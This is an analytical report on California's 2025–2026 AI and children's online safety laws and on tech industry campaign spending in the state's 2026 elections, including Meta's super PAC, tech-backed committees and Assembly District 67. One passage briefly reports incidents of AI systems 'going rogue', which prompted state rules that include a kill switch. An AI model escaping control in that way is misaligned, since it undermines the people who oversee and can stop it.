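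The version before that committee in July required companies to assess the risks to children, submit to independent audits and warn parents of serious danger. By default, a child could use a chatbot for no more than two hours a day. Prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation. AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot from children if it could foreseeably cause certain harms. SB 1119 addressed Newsom's objection about a ban by requiring companies to take measures to prevent those harms instead.

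A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to a California Senate release. No senator voted against it, so those who faced an election in 2026 can hardly have voted differently from those who did not.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10 along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported SB 1119, so legislators could vote for it without defying the whole industry. AB 1709, which Newsom signed the same day, is a harder test of whether the threat of spending deters legislators. It requires social media companies to either turn off features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay for users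 under 16 or ban those users altogether. The law directly affects Facebook and Instagram, and legislators passed it about two months before a general election. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it thought the law would in effect ban younger teenagers from social media.

Another of Padilla's bills, SB 300, did fail. It would have stopped chatbot platforms from producing sexually explicit material for children, and it passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that an Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on August 30, but gives no reason. Fear of Meta may have played a part, but the likelier explanation seems to be that Padilla's SB 1119 overlapped with much of it.

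Legislators regulated AI well beyond chatbots. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson knew of no other state with such a ban (*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, along with laws on workplace surveillance, AI in health care and the labelling of AI-generated material (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Labour unions had campaigned for the workplace bills, so legislators who voted for them had organised support. Newsom also vetoed some bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

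Newsom also returned to SB 1047, the subject of his best-known veto. In September, amid alarm over incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue, he ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the rules revived parts of the bill, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. He was still promoting the kill switch in November, when CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported on his wider policy recommendations.

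This record is hard to reconcile with a general chilling effect. The threat may still have led members to give up particular clauses or not introduce certain bills. Under the iceberg model, it could also have worked in 2025 and then weakened as voters grew more worried about AI. By the 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to an NBC poll cited in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026).

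### Other explanations for the vetoes and amendments

Newsom's own views explain the 2025 veto at least as well as the committee does. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, almost a year before META California became public. Shortly before that veto, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that "signing the wrong bills" over a few years could badly damage the state's competitiveness. He took much the same position in 2025, when he signed the bills that mainly required disclosure and safety procedures and rejected the one he thought would keep a product off the market. He then kept his promise to support a replacement.

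California's dependence on the industry gave him another reason to be cautious. Walters points out that the state's politicians rely on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the budget, even as they try to get tougher on AI. Companies used this dependence as leverage. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) described their threats to leave the state and advertisements in which TechNet, a trade association that includes Meta, urged the public to ask for a veto of AB 1064. Like a threat to fund an opponent, a threat to leave can work without being carried out. But it puts the state's revenue at risk rather than one member's seat, and companies could make it without a super PAC.

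Federal pressure is a weaker explanation. President Trump was hostile to AI regulation, and some legislators may have doubted that state laws would last. But the Senate had rejected the moratorium on such laws before Meta announced META California, and Newsom treated the president's position as a reason for California to act. When he signed the September 2026 bills, he mocked the White House and said that this was why California continued to lead.

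Lobbying is the strongest alternative to Haworth's explanation. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on it in California in 2025, a company record. The industry had also shown that it could win without an AI super PAC. Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, according to a CalMatters analysis republished by Route Fifty, and SB 1047 failed that year. In 2025 the lobbyists' requests were specific. In a September 19 letter to Newsom, the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that amendments had improved AB 1064 but that its definitions were still vague and its standard for what a company should know was unreasonable (CCIA, 2025). Officials who wanted to satisfy the industry could learn exactly what to change from such a letter, but not from Meta's announcement.

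Lobbying and the threat of election spending may also have worked together, as Haworth suggested when she described members reading about the super PAC on the same mornings they met lobbyists. A legislator might listen more carefully to a company that has just put $20 million into a political fund. Comparing drafts from before and after August 26 could show whether concessions sped up, but lobbying also peaks at the end of a session, so the super PAC might not be the cause. Wiener said that such spending had never really affected his approach to policy, and Bauer-Kahan complained of lobbyists rather than the super PAC, but few politicians would admit to changing a bill because they feared losing their seats.

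## What did tech money do in California's 2026 elections, and who else was spending?

Tech companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races for the California Legislature in 2026, and almost all the candidates favoured by new tech-backed committees won. Two of those committees were Grow California, which spent $24 million, and California Leads, which spent $17 million. Grow California was funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, and California Leads mostly by Meta and Google. META California, the committee critics attacked in 2025, is much harder to find in the published totals.

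### What META California spent

META California appears in the state regulator's lists of top donors for one large payment, $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing (FPPC, 2026). It was the campaign's sixth-largest donor. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each to the same campaign, although the three companies disagree about AI regulation. Rick Hasen, an election law professor, had pointed out in 2025 that Zuckerberg could also spend the money on ballot measures.

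The housing payment was 3% of the $20 million. The FPPC's lists leave out any advertisements or mail that META California bought for candidates itself, so they do not show which candidates it supported, how much it spent on them or how much it had left. The committee began 2026 with $19.7 million, so unless Meta gave it more, it had at most about $19.1 million after the housing payment.

Anastasakos reported that Meta had received $25 million back from its two committees by October 2026, but that total doesn't show how much each committee returned. Meta had put only $20 million into META California, so at least $5 million must have come from ATEP, Meta's national committee. The rest could have come from either. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica lists two $2 million payments that ATEP made on February 17, 2026.

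Meta's money also reached California candidates through other groups. The FPPC names the company as a top donor to the California Medical Association's campaign committee, which gave $75,000 to Focused on Affordability, a group supporting David Penaloza for the Assembly. California Leads gave the same group $100,000. A voter who received the group's mail would have had to look up who funded its donors to find Meta.

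News reports do not always name the committee. A photo caption in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) says that a "Meta-funded political action committee" supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member who won an Assembly seat. The committee could be META California or California Leads.

### Gains in the Legislature, losses higher up the ballot

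Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on legislative races by October 29, according to Johnson and Kimelman, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. Tech interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to those groups. They also paid for some or all of the spending by five of the ten biggest committees, whose large donors included Meta, Uber, Google and its co-founder Sergey Brin.

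After the election, Wolffe (2026) wrote in *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats* that Grow California and California Leads alone accounted for 30% of all independent spending on legislative races. One of the two percentages counts money that groups received, and the other counts money they spent. Wolffe's figure implies a final total of about $137 million. Subtracting the two committees' spending leaves about $96 million, close to the 2024 total. The committees can therefore account for nearly all the growth since then, if other groups would have spent the same amount without them.

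At least nine Democrats with business support won seats in the 120-member legislature, many of them against more progressive candidates backed by unions. If all nine had replaced Assembly members who voted for SB 1119, the 2026 chatbot bill, and had voted no, the bill would still have had 55 of the 41 votes it needed to pass. They could matter more when a vote is close, or in a committee where a few members can stop a bill.

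Tech donors did badly in the more prominent races. Many had backed Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, for governor, but he finished sixth in the June primary. Some then turned to Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary who had advanced to the November election. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and Evan Spiegel, a co-founder of Snap, each gave Becerra the maximum of $39,200 on June 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026).

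Two wealthy challengers from tech and investment also lost House races. The entrepreneur Ethan Agarwal lost heavily to Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat who supported a tax on billionaires, and the venture capitalist Eric Jones came third against Mike Thompson in Napa County. In Raw Story's *'Spanked': Insiders say voters sent these megadonors a stinging message*, the Democratic strategist Rob Flaherty said that "association with tech money is increasingly going to become a problem".

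Early assessments of the primary reflected these defeats. Two days after the vote, with ballots still uncounted, *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (Smith, 2026) named Big Tech the night's clear loser. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* also found that most of the industry's preferred candidates had fallen short, but noted some important victories. *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (Madden, 2026) reported that by late June, Silicon Valley advocates were pointing to their wins in legislative and local races as a sign of momentum.

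The Phoenix Project, a group critical of tech money in politics, explained the difference partly by the size of the races, since a million dollars has little effect in a campaign for governor but a large one in a smaller race. The group also wrote that the successful committees had chosen candidates with deep local roots and obscured their own links to the industry. If so, voters' distrust of technology companies would have done little to help the candidates those companies opposed, because few voters would have known who was paying.

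### Assembly District 67

The most disputed result came in Assembly District 67, which runs from Cerritos in Los Angeles County to Anaheim in Orange County. Sharon Quirk-Silva was leaving the seat, and most of the outside spending was on two Democrats running to replace her, according to Voice of OC (2026). Mark Pulido had served on the Cerritos city council. Ada Briceño, a former hotel worker, was co-president of the hospitality union Unite Here Local 11 and had led the Orange County Democratic Party.

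The two candidates with the most votes in California's June primary advance to the November election regardless of party, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). If a Republican takes one of the two places, two Democrats can end up competing for the other. Donors who want to keep a particular Democrat out of the Legislature therefore have good reason to spend in the primary, when fewer people vote and the main rivals belong to the same party.

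The state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Briceño, and in April her campaign's own polling put her well ahead of Pulido. Between April 9 and the primary on June 2, outside groups spent $9.2 million to promote Pulido or attack Briceño, according to Wolffe. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to support Briceño.

Pulido advanced and Briceño did not. She told Wolffe that he got through "because of the $10 million that was spent against me", but most of that money promoted him. Hews (2026) reported that by May 29 outside groups had spent about $5 million supporting Pulido, nearly $3 million opposing Briceño, and about $325,000 opposing another Democrat, Ali Taj, a former mayor of Artesia.

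Crystal Zermeño, a coordinator for the advocacy coalition California Common Good, broke the spending down by donor in an opinion piece, CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026). She put the total at $10 million, more than three times what outside groups spent the last time the seat was open:

| Spender in District 67 | For Pulido | Against Briceño | Share of $10 million |
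|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | $2.6 million | $1.5 million | 41% |
| California Leads | $1.2 million | None listed | 12% |
| Airbnb | $1.2 million | None listed | 12% |

Meta and Google started California Leads with equal gifts. If Meta supplied half of what the committee spent in the district, its share was $600,000, or about 6% of the total. Its share would have been 12% even if it had supplied all of the committee's money. Grow California, to which Meta is not a named donor, spent about seven times Meta's likely share. Any spending by META California would add to Meta's share, but the three spenders in the table already account for $6.5 million, enough to explain Wolffe's statement that most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen.

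Zermeño also wrote that about 98% of the outside money went to help Pulido. Wolffe's figures suggest about 95%, because of the cardrooms. Briceño's explanation is plausible because the spending was so one-sided, her polling lead disappeared in the weeks when the money arrived, and many voters would have known little about either candidate.

The evidence still does not justify her "absolutely". A campaign's private poll is weak evidence, and Pulido had support of his own. He won the Los Angeles County part of the district by 6,967 votes to Briceño's 3,321, according to the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026). That area includes Cerritos, where he had held office, so he might have won there without help. The count also excludes the Orange County part of the district, where Briceño had led the local party.

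We can infer even less about AI policy from the result. Even if Meta and Google cared only about AI, 88% of the money came from other sources. Airbnb had faced opposition in Anaheim over short-term rentals. Grow California's founders wanted a counterweight to organised labour, and Briceño was a union leader. Pulido beat the Republican Paulo Morales in November, but he and the other new members have yet to vote on an AI bill.

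The race may still matter more to legislators than these percentages suggest, because any member who doubted in 2025 that tech-funded committees would spend millions against a Democrat now has Briceño's race as an example.

### One interest group among many?

Zermeño wrote that billionaires whose fortunes had grown rapidly were using the money to handpick the Legislature, and that chains of committees made it hard for voters to see who was paying. In an article carried by the Times of San Diego, she said that in races where the billionaires got heavily involved, they outspent labour and community groups by four to six times. According to the article, the donors were acting entirely within campaign finance rules. Capital & Main, which produced the article, disclosed that it receives money from Unite Here, Briceño's union.

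MediaJustice, an advocacy group that campaigns on media and technology, made a similar case eight weeks before the November election. Its case study, *Big Tech's California Dreaming* (2026), traces the money behind political committees backed by AI and cryptocurrency interests, and the candidates those committees supported. Treating the two industries together makes sense if the concern is the political power of rich technology companies. But it makes the study less useful for judging how much anyone spent to stop AI regulation, because Larsen made his fortune in cryptocurrency and his committee's stated target was organised labour.

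Some candidates made the spending a campaign issue. Jackie Elward, a labour organiser who ran against Eric Lucan in a district north of San Francisco, told volunteers that "we are not going to allow a billionaire to take over", according to KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* (2026). Wealthy organisations also backed Elward. The FPPC lists $1.6 million in large contributions to a committee formed to support her.

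Other groups also spent heavily, which gives some support to the tech industry's defence that it advocates for itself like any other interest group. Committees backed by unions, businesses and other powerful groups had spent over $100 million by mid-October, according to LAist's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026).

The Transparency USA database, which covers all types of state campaigns, shows that a political committee of the care workers' union SEIU Local 2015 had raised $8.4 million by about June. A committee of oil and gas producers had raised $8.8 million, and one sponsored by the California Apartment Association, which represents landlords, had raised $4.9 million. Each sum is well below what Grow California or California Leads spent on legislative races alone, but unions and business groups often split their money among several committees.

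Unions also outspent tech interests in some legislative races. In Assembly District 68, the FPPC lists about $2.5 million in large contributions to a union-sponsored committee supporting Jessie Lopez, and $1.1 million to Focused on Affordability, which supported her opponent, Penaloza. These lists leave out what committees such as California Leads spent on their own, so they don't show the full balance between the two sides. But they suggest that Zermeño's ratio of four or six to one applies only to the races the billionaires cared about most.

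The largest sums went to ballot measures. The California Teachers Association's committee gave $60.5 million, three times META California's budget, to the campaign for Proposition 3, which would extend a tax on high incomes to fund schools and health care. A committee funded mainly by Brin and the investor John Doerr gave more, $158.5 million, to the campaign against Proposition 40, a one-time tax that its supporters called a billionaire tax. That campaign alone cost more than all the outside spending on legislative races.

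The comparison supports the industry's defence in one respect. If tech interests supplied somewhat more than 20% of the contributions to groups active in legislative races, most of the money still came from others. Anyone who accepts a teachers' union spending $60 million can't consistently object to Meta's $20 million for its size alone. The tech money in 2026 was unusual because it arrived so suddenly, with two new tech-backed committees accounting for almost a third of all independent spending on legislative races in one election.

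### Public First Action and Scott Wiener

AI companies also paid to elect people who favour regulation. Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs AI regulation, spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. The group receives substantial funding from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In November 2026 Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987.

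This leaves Wiener, and the advocates who share his views, open to a charge of double standards. They had objected to an AI company using its wealth to choose lawmakers, but an AI company's money then helped elect Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law. He had also criticised the new AI super PACs in 2025.

The spending totals do not help his side, because Public First Action spent at least two and a half times as much on his race as California Leads, which Meta only partly funds, spent in District 67.

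Before the 2026 campaign, Wiener said, speaking of outside money in general, that it did not shape his policies. His record offers some support for this. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 before Public First Action spent anything on his race for Congress, and SB 53 applies to Anthropic as well as its competitors. The group was rewarding a position he already held. Meta could make the same defence of any candidate it supported who had always opposed strict regulation.

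The two cases differ in law and structure. Wiener was running for federal office, so META California, which exists for state races, could not have opposed him there. Anthropic is a donor to a separate nonprofit, while Meta runs its own committee, so Hasen's objection to one man's control applies much more strongly to Meta. Meta's committee does better on disclosure, because federal law generally lets politically active nonprofits keep their donors private, although Anthropic's support for Public First Action is publicly known.

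The donors also want opposite things. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the group it funds wants more regulation. This difference is decisive for critics who complained that Meta would use its money to block protections for children, but it does not answer those who object to any corporate money in elections. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what AI laws require, since rules it can easily meet may cost its competitors more.

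Some candidates have refused to take either side. In June 2026, groups tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fought over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the winner "told them both to get lost".
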